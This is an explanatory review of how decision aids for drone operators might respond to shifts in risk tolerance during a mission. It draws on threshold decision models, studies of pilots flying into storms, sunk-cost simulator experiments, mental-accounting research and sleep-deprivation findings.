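# How automated decision aids should adapt to an operator's changing risk tolerance during a mission

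## Risk tolerance and the decisions an aid supports

A drone operator searching a river gorge for a missing walker may have only one strip of ground left to search, close to the rock and in gusty wind. The operator can make one more pass or bring the aircraft home. Software can help by estimating the chance of a crash or by recommending one of the two options. A sensible recommendation depends on how much risk the operator will accept, which may change between take-off and the last pass. How the software should respond to that change is a question for human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, and also draws on decision theory and military doctrine about risk.

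The operator is the person who carries out or supervises a task and makes the decisions. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023) uses the word more narrowly, for someone who operates a platform or weapon system. The wider sense also includes a commander who supervises several drones. A mission is a bounded task with a goal, a sequence of decisions and a point at which the operator can abandon it. A decision aid is software that assesses a situation or recommends an action but leaves the decision to the operator.

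Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, built a decision aid for one person supervising a fleet of search-and-rescue drones. The aid lists the actions available to the operator at that moment, such as changing a drone's altitude or dealing with a malfunction, estimates the long-run reward of each, and displays the few with the highest estimates. The operator can ignore them. The operator also sets how confident the image detector must be before a drone stops and raises an alert. That part of the system is adaptable, meaning that the person changes the settings.

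An adaptive aid changes its settings based on what it infers about the operator or the situation. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) tested one on 25 military students, who each commanded a simulated convoy mission with three drones while an eye tracker followed their gaze. If a student failed to look at a critical change within three seconds, the display showed a warning. Students performed better with the warnings than without them. But the aid adapted to attention, and the researchers did not estimate how much risk each student would accept. Few studies have directly tested aids that adapt to risk tolerance, so most arguments for or against them rely on inference from related research.

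### Risk tolerance, risk perception, stakes and limits

Risk tolerance is how much chance of a given loss a person will accept for a given gain. If the gain and the loss stay fixed, a change in the accepted chance reflects a change in the person's attitude, but if either one changes, the person may accept a different chance with the same attitude.

Risk perception is how large a person believes a risk to be. An operator who thinks the last pass carries an 8% chance of a crash, when the true figure is 15%, may fly it without having a high tolerance for risk. A better estimate would correct that mistake, but making the aid more or less cautious would not.

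Hunter (2002), in *Risk Perception and Risk Tolerance in Aircraft Pilots*, tried to measure perception and tolerance separately. About 400 pilots who visited a Federal Aviation Administration website completed the study. They rated the danger of short flying scenarios from 1 to 100, then played exercises that rewarded some risk-taking, such as choosing between a gap separating two thunderstorms and a longer, safer route around them. Pilots who rated bad weather as more dangerous took slightly fewer weather risks in the exercises, with correlations between 0.1 and 0.2 in size. Hunter also asked about hazardous events in the previous two years, such as running worryingly low on fuel. Pilots who saw less danger in bad weather reported somewhat more of these events, while the tolerance scores from the exercises had no detectable relation to them. However, the exercises may have measured tolerance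 poorly, since the two weather exercises correlated at only about 0.5 with each other and about 0.2 with the third, so these results are weak evidence that tolerance hardly matters.

The size of the stakes is harder to separate from risk tolerance, and researchers do not always separate them. Hunter defines tolerance as the amount of risk a person will accept in pursuit of a goal, and adds that it depends on how much the person values the goal. His example is a survey in which pilots said they would take more risks to get home for Thanksgiving and Christmas than to fly medicine to a remote village. Under a stricter definition that separates tolerance from the stakes, those pilots were describing how much they valued the trips.

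*Pilots' Risk Perception and Risk Tolerance Using Graphical Risk-Proxy Gradients* (Knecht and Frazier, 2015) shows how much stakes alone can change behaviour. Thirty pilots drew routes on paper weather maps, where each colour stood for stated odds of significant damage to the aircraft. On every map they drew one route for a day with fuel at its normal price and no hurry, and another for a day when fuel cost twice as much and they were late for an important engagement. On the most dangerous map, the highest risk along the route rose on average from about 1 in 900 to about 1 in 300. On the other two maps it roughly doubled. Since the same people drew both routes on the same page, they probably accepted more risk because the trip had become more valuable, rather than because they had become more daring. Knecht and Frazier treat the accepted level of risk as the tolerance itself, so by their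 definition tolerance did rise.

In Knecht and Frazier's study, the three maps looked identical but carried different odds. A pilot with a fixed risk limit should have kept to it on all three, but the average accepted risk rose from about 1 in 2,000 on the safest map to about 1 in 450 on the most dangerous. Knecht and Frazier suspect that some pilots followed the colours and paid little attention to the numbers. This misreading would look the same as greater risk tolerance in a log of the pilots' choices.

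The authorised risk limit is the level of risk that the organisation or commander has approved for the mission. The U.S. Army's *Risk Management* (2021), a manual for commanders and staffs, tells higher command to give subordinates "the level of risk the responsible commander is willing to accept". The manual calls this level "risk tolerance", but it belongs to the commander and does not change when the operator grows bolder or more cautious. The manual also says that risk decisions should be made at the appropriate level of command, so an operator who wants to exceed the limit should ask someone with the authority to approve it.

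### The risk threshold

A short calculation connects these quantities. Let p be the probability of losing the drone on the last pass. Count bringing it home now as zero. Finishing the search and then coming home gains G over that, and losing the drone costs L. The expected value of the pass is

(1 − p) × G − p × L

and the pass is worth making when this is greater than zero. Collecting the terms in p gives the condition

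p < G / (G + L).

The right-hand side is the risk threshold. An operator, or an aid that uses the operator's values, abandons the risky option when the probability of loss exceeds this threshold.

Suppose finishing the gorge is worth 1 unit and the drone is worth 9. The threshold is 1/10, or 10%. At exactly that risk, ten passes would on average bring nine successes worth 9 in total and one crash that loses 9, so the operator has no reason to prefer either option. The operator then learns that the walker's phone last connected to the network from inside the gorge. This makes the remaining strip more valuable, so G rises to 2.25 and the threshold to 2.25/11.25, or 20%. An operator who puts the risk at 15% would have turned back before this news and should fly on after it, although the operator's attitude to losing the drone has not changed.

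The formula comes from medicine. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write this threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treatment to a patient who has the disease and H is the harm to a patient who does not. For the drone, "treat" becomes "abort" and "disease" becomes "this pass would end in a crash". The benefit of aborting is saving the drone, L, and the harm is giving up a search that would have succeeded, G. The threshold is then 1/(1 + L/G), which equals G/(G + L). Djulbegovic and colleagues also add a weight for how much the decision-maker minds the harms of treatment relative to those of the disease, because patients facing the same medical facts can reasonably want different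 things. Two operators looking into the same gorge can also reasonably want different things.

Engineers who study when to abandon a mission use an equivalent set of costs. In *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring*, Sun, Hu and Ye (2025) assign one cost to an unfinished mission and add another if the aircraft is lost. If the flight home is safe and there is only one decision to make, aborting has the lower expected cost when the chance of losing the aircraft by continuing exceeds the mission cost divided by the sum of the two costs. In their example, a drone inspecting power lines in the mountains, both costs are 2,000, which would put this threshold at 50%. They took the aircraft's cost from earlier work but call the cost of mission failure "more subjective", and they tested how varying it changed their results. An aid's designer faces the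 same difficulty, because a drone has a purchase price but someone has to judge the cost of an unfinished search.

The flight home is not always safe, which raises the threshold. If the drone has a probability q of being lost on the way back, aborting has an expected value of −qL instead of zero, and the pass is worth making when p is below (G + qL)/(G + L). With the original stakes and a 5% risk of loss on the return flight, the threshold rises from 10% to 14.5%.

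Sun and colleagues prove that beyond a certain point in a mission, aborting is never the better choice, because turning back near the end avoids little danger and still forfeits the mission's whole value. In the simplest version of their model, the best policy during a middle period can even be to continue with a drone that is certainly defective. A warning that justifies aborting early in a flight may therefore not justify it later, even if the operator's risk tolerance stays the same. This makes the evidence that pilots accept more risk as a flight goes on harder to interpret, because some of that increase could be sound judgement about a changed situation.

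### Utility

The calculation so far treats a loss of 9 units as nine times as important as a gain of 1, but people need not value outcomes in proportion to their size. Utility measures how much a person values an outcome, and the threshold formula also works when G and L are differences in utility.

Suppose the operator's position is worth 0 units if the drone crashes, 9 if it returns with the strip unsearched, and 10 if it returns with the search complete. If utility equals the number of units, the threshold is 10%, as before. If utility is the square root of the units, the outcomes are worth 0, 3 and about 3.16. Finishing the search then adds only about 0.16, while a crash would lose 3, so the threshold falls to about 5%. Economists call a person with this kind of curve, which flattens as outcomes improve, risk-averse. If utility is the square of the units, the outcomes are worth 0, 81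 and 100. Finishing then adds 19, and the threshold rises to 19%, which makes the operator risk-seeking.

Here the drone and the search are worth the same as at the start, so a move from 10% to 19% is a change in risk tolerance in the strict sense. It is almost the same size as the move the phone message produced. The table compares several versions of the decision at the gorge, including one in which the organisation has set a limit of 12%.

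| What has changed | Chance of loss, as the operator believes it | Operator's risk threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% | 10% | Turn back |
| Risk perception: the wind seems to have eased | 8% | 10% | Make the pass |
| Stakes: the search is worth 2.25 instead of 1 | 15% | 20% | Make the pass |
| Risk tolerance: utility is now the square of the units | 15% | 19% | Make the pass |
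| Stakes, as above, with an authorised risk limit of 12% | 15% | 20% | The operator would go, but lacks the authority |

An aid that records only the operator's choice could not distinguish the second, third and fourth rows, but each requires a different response. If the operator is mistaken about the wind, the aid should provide a better estimate, and if there is news about the walker, it should update the value of the search. The question of whether the aid should follow the operator's risk tolerance arises only when the operator's utility changes.

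### Where risk tolerance can enter an aid

In *Human Decision Making*, Fischhoff describes decision aids as combining a person's beliefs and values to produce a recommendation. Fischhoff adds that the display must convey how definite the recommendation is, and that the same people can express inconsistent preferences when a problem is posed in different but formally equivalent ways. Risk tolerance can therefore affect the option an aid recommends, the words it uses and the confidence it states.

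An aid's recommendation depends on its risk threshold. If the estimated risk is 15%, an aid with a 10% threshold recommends going home, while one with a 20% threshold recommends the pass. A designer can also build in a risk tolerance without stating it. Barr and colleagues' program ranks actions by expected reward, so any attitude to losing a drone must be part of the reward the designers chose.

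An aid can reword a recommendation without changing it. "An 85% chance of bringing the drone back" and "a 15% chance of losing it" describe the same pass using different frames, or ways of describing an option. An aid could choose a frame to suit a cautious or bold operator, or to counteract that caution or boldness.

An aid can express confidence about the level of risk or about which choice is better. The 15% risk estimate depends on the wind, rock and aircraft, so it should be the same for every operator. If an aid quoted 8% to make a bold operator comfortable, or 25% to frighten one, it would lose its calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Confidence that going home is the better choice also depends on the operator's risk threshold. If the aid can only place the risk between 12% and 18%, going home is clearly right for an operator with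 a threshold of 10% and clearly wrong for one with a threshold of 20%, but at a threshold of 15% the aid cannot determine which choice is better.

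## Evidence from pilots that accepted risk rises during a flight

An aid that uses a single risk threshold for the whole flight will sometimes give poor advice if the operator's own threshold changes along the way. Much of the evidence that it changes comes from studies of pilots who met bad weather, in which radar or a flight simulator recorded both the danger and what the pilot did. None of these studies tested an aid that adapts to risk tolerance, so applying their findings to such an aid requires inference.

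Flying on into bad weather is a common example of plan continuation, keeping to the original plan when new information favours changing it. *A Systematic Review of Multilevel Influenced Risk-Taking in Helicopter and Small Airplane* links it to an internal pressure to reach the destination. But pilots can also continue because they think the weather is better than it is, or because turning back would be worse now than an hour earlier. In either case, their risk tolerance may be unchanged since take-off.

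### Storm encounters near Dallas

Rhoda and Pawlak (1999), in *An Assessment of Thunderstorm Penetrations and Deviations by Commercial Aircraft*, matched weather radar to the tracks of aircraft arriving at Dallas-Fort Worth and Dallas Love Field. About 4,300 aircraft arrived during the 63 hours studied, on nine thunderstorm days in 1997, and 1,279 of them had a total of 1,952 encounters with storms. An analyst watched animations of the weather and flight tracks and judged which aircraft had turned to avoid a storm. Pilots flew around the storm in 642 encounters and through it in 1,310, or about two thirds.

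In nearly all the encounters within 20 to 30 km of the airport, pilots flew through the weather, even when it was heavy (level 3 or above on the U.S. National Weather Service's six-level rain scale). Air traffic controllers' rule of thumb that pilots generally avoid such weather worked fairly well far from the airport. Storm intensity was a good predictor of pilots' decisions there, and a statistical model that used it predicted more than 80% of them correctly. Close to the airport, so few pilots turned away that Rhoda and Pawlak could not link the decision to any feature of the weather.

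The table shows how often pilots flew through heavy weather in different circumstances.

| Heavy-weather encounters | Share in which the pilot flew through |
|---|---|
| More than 25 km from the airport | 26% (157 of 611) |
| Within 25 km of the airport | 90% (266 of 297) |
| No other aircraft on the route in the previous ten minutes | 26% (79 of 298) |
| Another aircraft on the route in the previous ten minutes | 56% (344 of 610) |
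| Not running late | 15% (79 of 531) |
| More than 15 minutes late | 51% (39 of 77) |

Having another aircraft ahead mattered most near the runway. Within 25 km, more than 90% of the pilots who were following another aircraft flew through heavy weather, compared with 43% of those who were not. The pilots with nobody ahead show how much closeness to the airport matters on its own. Subtracting the counts near the airport from the totals shows that these pilots flew through heavy weather in 23% of their encounters farther out. The rise from there to 43% is much smaller than the rise from 26% to 90% among all pilots.

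A pilot following another aircraft has better information, because everyone on the approach shares a radio frequency and pilots use it to report rough rides and abandoned landings. If the aircraft ahead came through safely, the next pilot can reasonably think the storm is less dangerous than it looks. That would be a change in risk perception, and it may be mistaken. Rhoda and Pawlak warn that wind shear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction, can build up in the few minutes between one aircraft and the next.

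Rhoda and Pawlak counted a flight as late if it had already flown 15 minutes longer than scheduled when it reached the edge of the radar's coverage. Their data for encounters within 25 km of the airport are inconsistent, because the totals for flights that were not late imply 356 heavy-weather encounters, when there were only 297 for all flights. Beyond 25 km, where the data do not have this problem, pilots flew through heavy weather in 39% of late-flight encounters and 18% of the others, although only 36 encounters involved late flights. Even if the difference is real, it could come from higher stakes, since a pilot who is behind schedule loses more by taking a detour and may have less fuel for one.

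Pilots turned away from storms about half as often at night as by day, although Rhoda and Pawlak had thought they might do so more often because lightning is easier to see in the dark. Around storms with frequent lightning, pilots deviated in 60% of daytime encounters and 31% of night-time ones. Around storms with no lightning, the figures were 27% and 11%. Rhoda and Pawlak suggest that pilots may judge a storm partly by its appearance in daylight, which would again make this a matter of perception. Tiredness could also play a part, but radar tracks cannot show how tired a crew was.

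Two other comparisons showed no difference. Airlines did not differ detectably in how often their pilots flew through storms, so the pattern probably does not come from a few companies with bold policies. Pilots who had to make several turns before landing, and so had more to do, flew through heavy weather near the airport about as often as pilots who came straight in. But only 16 of those encounters involved a straight approach, so this is a weak test of whether workload matters.

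### Chicago, where the weather mattered more

Lin and Balakrishnan (2013), in *Prediction of Terminal-area Weather Penetration based on Operational Factors*, looked for similar influences among flights arriving at Chicago O'Hare on eight stormy days in 2008. They used maps from an existing model that estimates the probability that a pilot will avoid each patch of sky, and tried to predict which flights would cross a patch where that probability was 80% or more.

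Lin and Balakrishnan used a random forest, which builds many decision trees from random parts of the data and combines their votes. To measure each variable's importance, they shuffled its values and recorded how much worse the predictions became. The amount of bad weather within 50 km of the airport had the highest importance score, at 22.7. The number of aircraft that had used the same path in the previous half hour scored 10.6, and three measures of delay scored between 3.9 and 5.5. The time a flight spent in the area around the airport was the only operational variable to score close to the weather, at 16.3, but that time is known only after the flight lands, and avoiding storms can make it longer. They concluded that operational factors are secondary to the weather.

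This casts some doubt on the Dallas result for late flights. Storms cause delays, so the late flights at Dallas may have arrived when the weather was more widespread and left less room for a detour. Rhoda and Pawlak did not adjust for this when they compared late flights with the others, whereas the Chicago model included both weather and delay.

But the Chicago study was not a sensitive test of delay either. An importance score does not give the size or direction of an effect, and variables that carry similar information, as the three measures of delay probably do, can split the importance between them. Few flights also crossed severe weather, about 66 of some 4,400 in a typical test. Using a simple majority vote, the model flagged about 600 flights, of which 51 had crossed severe weather. With so many false alarms, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of delay.

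The Chicago researchers also studied individual days, which bear more directly on risk tolerance. On 2 July 2008 a line of storms reached the airport in the late afternoon. Over twenty aircraft flew through severe weather as it approached, and once the storm was overhead most of them had no other way to land at O'Hare. That evening, after the storms had weakened and traffic had thinned, pilots had more freedom. One aircraft briefly crossed a patch with the highest possible rating, while most others in the same stream avoided it. Lin and Balakrishnan took this as a sign that pilots differ in risk tolerance, but it does not show that any one pilot became more tolerant during the flight.

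### Why flight records cannot isolate risk tolerance

A follow-up study at Memphis gives a fairer comparison, because pilots in different phases of flight met the same storms. *Aircraft Encounters with Thunderstorms in Enroute vs. Terminal Airspace Above Memphis, Tennessee* (Rhoda, Kocab and Pawlak, 2002) compared 1,187 aircraft passing over the city with 728 arriving to land, over six days in 1999. The pilots passing over flew through level 2 rain only six times and never through anything stronger. The arriving pilots flew through rain of level 2 or above hundreds of times.

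The two groups had very different options. A pilot at cruising height can often fly over a storm, or avoid it with a turn of ten or twenty degrees that adds almost nothing to the journey. A pilot who turns away in the last minutes before landing usually loses a place in the queue and may meet more storms on the next attempt. In extreme cases the aircraft has only enough fuel for one approach before it must go to another airport. In the Dallas tracks, aircraft that deviated within 25 km of the airport flew much longer paths on average, while those that deviated farther out added very little distance.

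The threshold formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose one captain always considers storm damage worse than a detour by the equivalent of 5,000 minutes of delay. Far from the airport, flying through the storm saves 5 minutes, so the captain's risk threshold is 5/5,005, or about 0.1%. Close to the runway, flying through saves 40 minutes, and the threshold rises to 40/5,040, or about 0.8%. If going around for another approach has a 0.5% risk of damage, the threshold rises further, to (40 + 25)/5,040, or about 1.3%. The captain now accepts about 13 times as much risk as when far from the airport, with the same attitude to delay and damage.

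These invented numbers show that a pilot with constant tolerance would accept much more risk if the alternatives became bad enough. They do not prove that tolerance stays constant in real flights. To detect a change in tolerance, a researcher would need to know how dangerous the pilot thought the storm was and how bad the pilot expected a detour to be, neither of which radar records.

Perception probably also changes near the airport. Rhoda and Pawlak point out that crews there are busier and have less time to look outside. Onboard radar picks up more ground clutter, and crews may be flying too low to assess the most intense part of the storm. But controllers near many airports have to pass on wind shear alerts, which they do not have for storms farther away, and a pilot who flies on without receiving an alert may be reassured by its absence.

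Private pilots and others who fly outside the airlines show a similar pattern. Boyd (2017), in *In-flight decision-making by general aviation pilots operating in areas of extreme thunderstorms*, found that they were more likely to be inside a thunderstorm's hazard zone when landing than when en route. The pattern does not depend on airline schedules, but it is unclear whether these pilots accepted more risk, misjudged the storm or had fewer ways to avoid it.

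West, a meteorologist at the U.S. National Weather Service, offers a psychological explanation in *The “Barn Door” Effect*. West had noticed that horses became hard to turn once they could see the barn, and thought that pilots who can see the runway behave similarly. In 20 thunderstorm cases at Atlanta in 2009, aircraft kept landing through or near the storms until one crew refused the approach, and then the crews behind refused too. In one case the landings continued for more than 38 minutes.

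The sight of the runway does not easily explain why the approaches suddenly stopped, because the crews who refused were also close to their destination. A whole queue of pilots is unlikely to have become more cautious in the same minute. More probably, they took the refusal as a sign that the approach had become dangerous, or some already wanted to refuse and found it easier after another crew had done so. The weather may also have got worse. West's cases are good evidence that pilots copy one another, but weak evidence that their risk tolerance rises as the runway comes into view.

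Selection is also a problem. Cautious crews that wait outside the area or go to another airport never appear among the encounters close to the runway, so the pilots who remain could be bolder on average even if nobody's risk tolerance has changed. Distance from the airport also doesn't measure time in the air, since an aircraft 20 km from landing may have been flying for one hour or for ten. Lin and Balakrishnan found that flights from farther away were more likely to cross severe weather. This might suggest that commitment grows with time, but they give more ordinary explanations. Long flights tend to use larger aircraft, which may cope better with storms, and controllers are less likely to hold long flights on the ground when bad weather is coming.

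### Experiments on distance flown

Flight simulators let researchers control what weather a pilot meets and when. Several teams have used them to test whether pilots take more risk because of the time and effort they have already spent. Psychologists call this the sunk-cost effect, which *Motivational Reasons for Biased Decisions* defines as a tendency to continue once a person has invested money, effort or time. The paper gives the example of the supersonic airliner Concorde, whose backers kept funding it after costs had risen and its financial success had become unclear.

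Time already flown cannot be recovered, so it should not affect a pilot's decision about whether to continue. The distance remaining should affect it, and on a fixed route that distance shrinks as time flown increases. A pilot near the destination may reasonably continue because little danger remains, as in the mathematical model of mission abort by Sun and colleagues. So if pilots in an experiment continue more often late in a flight, this does not necessarily show a sunk-cost effect or a rise in risk tolerance.

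*Effects of distance flown on pilot decision making in continued flight* (2024) reports the most direct test. Thirty-six licensed pilots each flew two simulated flights under visual flight rules, which require pilots to stay clear of cloud and have a minimum level of visibility. On one flight the weather worsened along a coast, and on the other a layer of cloud spread beneath the aircraft as it crossed a mountain range. The researchers varied how far pilots had flown before they had to decide whether to continue. After the decision, the pilots completed separate measures of risk perception, risk taking and situational awareness.

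Pilots broke the visual flight rules in 42% of the flights. Those who had flown farther were more likely to continue in the coastal scenario, which encouraged "scud running", or flying low to stay beneath the cloud. The researchers report no such effect for the mountain crossing. Pilots who continued perceived the risks differently and were more tolerant of risk than those who stopped. The researchers concluded that willingness to accept risk can increase with the time invested in a flight.

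This is the best evidence for a real shift in tolerance, because the researchers measured tolerance separately from perception. But they compared pilots who continued with pilots who stopped, and those who continued may already have been more tolerant of risk before the flight. The pilots also answered after deciding, and those who had just broken the rules might have wanted to describe the risk as acceptable. To show that tolerance rose during a flight, the researchers would have needed to measure it at least twice in the same pilot.

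Earlier experiments found the opposite effect of distance. In *The Role of Situation Assessment and Flight Experience in Pilots' Decisions* (Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare, 2002), pilots on a simulated cross-country flight met bad weather either early or late. Those who met it early flew longer into it before turning away, although they had invested less in the flight. They also estimated the weather more optimistically. Wiegmann and colleagues concluded that the pilots' behaviour came at least partly from misjudging the conditions and from inexperience, rather than from a growing willingness to take risks as they invested more in the flight.

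Saxton (2008), in *The Influence of Motivation and Investment on the Length of Time*, added money to this design. Forty pilots with instrument ratings, which qualify them to fly in cloud, took part in a simulated flight of about 42 minutes from Daytona Beach to Gainesville in Florida. They were asked to imagine they were carrying a liver for a patient. Every pilot received $25, and half were promised another $20 if they reached Gainesville. The weather began to worsen after 12 minutes for half the pilots and after 30 minutes for the others. Saxton also simulated a radio failure, so pilots could not ask controllers for permission to continue under instrument rules and had to either fly on visually or turn away.

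Saxton recorded how many minutes each pilot flew into the worsening weather, up to a maximum of 15. The averages were:

| | Weather worsened early | Weather worsened late |
|---|---|---|
| $20 bonus for arriving | 12.8 minutes | 7.0 minutes |
| No bonus | 7.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |

Pilots who were offered a bonus and met the weather early continued longest. If sunk costs had driven the decision, pilots who met the weather late should have continued longer, especially when they were close to earning a bonus. The bonus made a clear difference early in the flight but no statistically significant difference late in it. Part of the gap between the early and late bonus groups may come from how Saxton counted the minutes, because a pilot who met the weather after 30 minutes had only about 12 minutes left to fly, while one who met it early could reach the 15-minute maximum. That would explain at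 most about three minutes of the nearly six-minute gap.

The study has other weaknesses. The simulator displayed better weather than Saxton had specified, many pilots probably knew the route, and flat ground let them descend to about 1,500 feet and continue. Saxton also thought the $20 bonus might be too small to matter to some pilots. Even a larger effect would not have shown that risk tolerance had changed, because a bonus changes the stakes.

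Saxton favours a similar explanation for why pilots who met bad weather early flew on, as do Wiegmann and colleagues. A pilot who has just read a forecast of good weather may not believe the first signs that it was wrong, and may fly on while trying to make sense of them. By the end of a flight the forecast is old, and the pilot trusts the view from the window instead. Saxton also cites Burian, Orasanu and Hitt, who found that pilots continued more often when the weather worsened gradually than when it changed quickly.

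Misjudging the weather and accepting more risk can also occur together. Wiegmann and Goh (2000), in *Visual Flight Rules (VFR) Flight into Adverse Weather*, gave 32 trainee pilots without instrument ratings the same simulated flight and let visibility fall below the legal minimum after about 45 minutes. The pilots then had five minutes to decide whether to divert. The best predictors of their choice were how accurately they estimated the visibility, how highly they rated their own skill and judgement, and how often they said they took risks. Because all the pilots met the bad weather at the same point, the experiment shows that attitudes to risk differ between pilots but cannot show whether they change during a flight.

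The findings on experience suggest that pilots continue for different reasons. In the 2002 experiment, pilots with more flying hours turned away sooner. In the 2024 experiment, the bolder pilots who continued tended to be more active and better qualified than the others. Inexperienced pilots may often continue because they misread the weather, while some experienced pilots read it correctly and believe they can handle it.

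The simulator evidence for a rise in tolerance is thin. One experiment found that pilots who had flown farther were more likely to continue, but only in one of its two scenarios. Two others found that pilots who had flown less persisted longer, at least under some conditions. None of these experiments tracked a single pilot's tolerance through a flight, so designers should treat a rise as possible but not build an aid that assumes one on every mission.

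### Measuring a change directly

The route-drawing study by Knecht and Frazier suggests a way to get better evidence. The pilots could see the odds of damage, so the researchers did not have to guess them from radar.

Each map showed three storm areas in eight colours, with narrow, safer gaps between them. The straight line from departure to destination ran through the colour marking the greatest risk, so every pilot had to choose between a shorter route and a safer one. Knecht and Frazier recorded the length of each route and the highest risk it crossed. If a pilot's route crosses an area marked 1 in 1,000 but bends to avoid one marked 1 in 300, the highest risk the pilot will accept for that saving in distance probably lies between the two.

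Every pilot drew routes under every condition, so the researchers could compare each pilot's choices across conditions. Habitual boldness therefore can't explain the differences between conditions, as it might explain differences between pilots who continued and pilots who stopped. The researchers could also compare the risk pilots accepted with an authorised limit, and in more than half the flights it exceeded what formal national policy goals allowed.

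The pilots drew all their routes on paper in one sitting, so the study could not show whether tolerance changes during a flight. Researchers could test that by giving pilots one map before take-off, another halfway through a simulated mission and a third near the end. The shapes could vary so that pilots did not repeat their earlier route, but the odds, the possible savings in distance and the stated value of the trip would have to stay the same. Some pilots would still misread the odds, as they did in the original study. But if they misread them in the same way each time, a pilot who crossed more dangerous colours on the last map than on the first would show a change that neither the stakes nor a lack of alternatives could explain.

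## How earlier outcomes, fatigue and time pressure change risk taking

If pilots accepted more risk on the last map than on the first, researchers would still have to find out why. By the end of a mission, an operator may have had a success or a setback, missed sleep, worked for hours without a break, run short of time or narrowly avoided a crash. Each of these could change how much risk the operator takes, though not all in the same direction. Most of the evidence comes from gambling games and medical work, and none of it comes from tests of an aid that adapts to risk tolerance.

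### Earlier gains and losses

Gamblers who are ahead sometimes bet more freely, as if they were playing with the casino's money. Economists call this the house-money effect and usually explain it by mental accounting, the habit of mentally sorting money by where it came from. A loss that comes out of recent winnings feels milder than one that comes out of savings. Li and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, asked about 250 people whether it would hurt more to lose $9 or to lose $9 after winning $30, and 82% chose the plain loss.

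The break-even effect is the tendency to take more risks after a loss when the gamble could recover it. It fits a wider tendency to gamble when every option looks like a loss. Li and Feldman found that 84% of people preferred a sure $100 to an even chance of $200 or nothing. When the same amounts were losses, 56% preferred the gamble.

The gorge example shows how large this effect could be. An operator whose utility was the square root of the units had a risk threshold of about 5%. Suppose the stakes stay the same, but this operator starts to think of a completed search, worth 10 units, as breaking even. Bringing the drone home with the strip unsearched now feels like losing 1 unit, and crashing it feels like losing 10. If the pain of a loss grows with its square root, the utilities are 0 for finishing, −1 for going home and about −3.16 for a crash. The threshold rises to 1/3.16, or about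 32%, because continuing is better than going home whenever the chance of a crash is below that.

*The role of mental accounting in risk-taking and spending* (Dan, 2025) combined 36 studies of how people behave after a windfall. Some measured risk taking and others measured spending, but the effect did not differ detectably between them. In studies that recorded an amount, such as the size of a bet, people with a windfall scored 0.37 standard deviations higher than people without one (g = 0.37). If the scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen person with a windfall would outscore one without a windfall about 60% of the time.

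The effect shrank as conditions came closer to real life, from 0.51 in questionnaires and 0.43 in laboratories to 0.17 in field experiments, where it was not statistically significant. Journals are more likely to publish positive results than null ones, and when Dan corrected for this, the overall effect fell to about 0.07. At that size, the person with the windfall would score higher only 52% of the time. Results also varied so much across studies that a new one could plausibly find the opposite effect.

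Dan's results were steadier for studies that offered a choice between two options, a task closer to deciding whether to continue or turn back. People with a windfall were about 1.3 times as likely to choose the risky or expensive option, and correcting for publication bias hardly changed this. But the figure was only 1.14 in laboratories, and none of the two-option studies took place in the field.

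Li and Feldman also repeated three questions that Richard Thaler, the economist who developed the theory of mental accounting, had asked business students. They put the questions to about 500 Americans online. In each question, the gamble paid about as much on average as the safe option.

| Imagined situation | Gamble on offer | Took it in Thaler's study | Took it in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|
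| Just won $30 | Even chance of winning or losing $9 | 70% | 28% |
| Just lost $30 | Even chance of winning or losing $9 | 40% | 17% |
| Just lost $30 | One-in-three chance of $30, instead of a sure $10 | 60% | 24% |

Most people in the replication refused every gamble, but participants were more willing to bet after a win than after a loss, as Thaler's students had been. However, everyone imagined a win or a loss before answering, so the win may have made people bolder or the loss may have made them more cautious. The evidence for a break-even effect is weaker. More people took the gamble that could recover the $30 than the one that could not, but Li and Feldman point out that the first gamble also could not lead to a further loss, which could explain the difference.

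People also said they were more willing to go to a game in a snowstorm if they had paid for the tickets. In Li and Feldman's study, 32% said they would go if they had bought the tickets for $40, compared with 14% if friends had given them the tickets. This resembles the sunk-cost explanation for pilots who fly on. Yet only 24% said they would keep playing tennis with a painful elbow because they had paid $300 for a club membership, so past spending does not outweigh every drawback.

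A higher threshold after a success need not come from mental accounting. Suppose the operator with square-root utility has already found another walker, which is worth 20 units whatever happens next. The possible totals are now 20, 29 and 30 instead of 0, 9 and 10, and the threshold rises from about 5% to about 9%. The utility curve hasn't changed, but a crash matters less to someone who has already achieved a lot. The same curve also implies more caution after a loss, the opposite of the break-even effect.

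### Sleep loss

*The effects of sleep deprivation on risky decision making* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025), a review, concluded that sleep loss can make people take either more or less risk. The direction depended on their sex, how long they had been awake, whether the choice involved gains or losses, and which task was used, among other things. *Fear/Anxiety and Sleep Deprivation Combine to Predict Courage* (Gibbons, McManus and colleagues, 2025) cites this review and reports that 25 of 32 studies in it linked sleep deprivation to riskier decisions, a count that makes the evidence look more consistent than it is.

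Sleep loss could increase risk taking by changing how people respond to wins and losses. *Sleep deprivation elevates expectation of gains and attenuates response to losses* (2007) examines brain activity in people who gambled after 24 hours without sleep and concludes that sleep loss raises the expectation of winning and dulls the reaction to losing.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making*, looked for a similar change in behaviour. They kept 37 male students awake for 36 hours and had them play a dice game seven times. Before each roll, a player bet on one number or on a group of two, three or four. A bet on one number won or lost 1,000 yuan, and a bet on four won or lost 100. The riskier single-number bet is also much worse on average, losing about 667 yuan while the four-number bet gains about 33.

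Players made more of the bad bets after 20 hours awake. They also became less likely to switch to a safer bet after losing a risky one. Xu and colleagues report that this second change began after 8 hours of sleep deprivation, but they counted from 7 a.m., so the players had been awake only until mid-afternoon. The study had no rested group for comparison, so boredom with the game or the time of day could also explain the changes.

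A failure to learn from losses can look like a taste for risk. *Framing effect, probability distortion, and gambling tendency without feedback* explains that rested players who see the results of their bets can learn which ones to avoid. Sleepy players who learn more slowly will seem bolder by the end, even if both groups are equally willing to take risks. In earlier studies that gave no feedback, a night without sleep did not change risk seeking, although one of those studies found an increase after a longer period of restricted sleep. The paper's own experiment also found no change in gambling after two nights of short sleep.

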